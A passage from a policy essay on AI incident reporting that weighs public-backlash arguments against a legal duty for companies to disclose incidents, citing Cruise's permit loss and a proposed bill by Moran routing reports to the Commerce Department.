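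The argument can also seem to treat deaths as a public relations problem. Under it, a harm matters only if the American public notices and reacts, which gives no reason to worry about the theft of hundreds of millions of Mexican records or about slow harms that nobody traces to AI. It could even justify spending on crisis communications in place of prevention. A supporter could answer that a good rule protects people even if legislators vote for it for a narrow reason. But if a few years pass without a backlash, legislators who supported the rule only to prevent one will have little reason to renew it.

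The argument also gives companies a reason to be secretive. If the damage comes from public anger, a company can avoid it either by preventing an accident or by hiding one. Croxton and colleagues asked in 2024 whether a company that found a dangerous flaw would tell anyone or "quietly patch it up". CNAS's July 2026 article cites Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research, who says companies face less pressure to disclose incidents that stay within their own systems. An OpenAI employee had told TIME that related incidents had "been happening for a while" internally.

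Cruise's experience is the best answer, since it lost its permit partly because it stayed silent. But a company is punished for silence only if someone finds out, and an incident on its own servers may have no outside witnesses. A legal duty to report is therefore more dependable than a company's fear of scandal. Moran's bill would create such a duty and let companies file an early report in good faith and add details later. The reports would go to the Commerce Department, and the most serious would go on to congressional leaders, so officials could learn of an accident that the public never heard about. Someone who fears a backlash might see that as an advantage, but a safety advocate who relies on public pressure to change companies' behavior would not.
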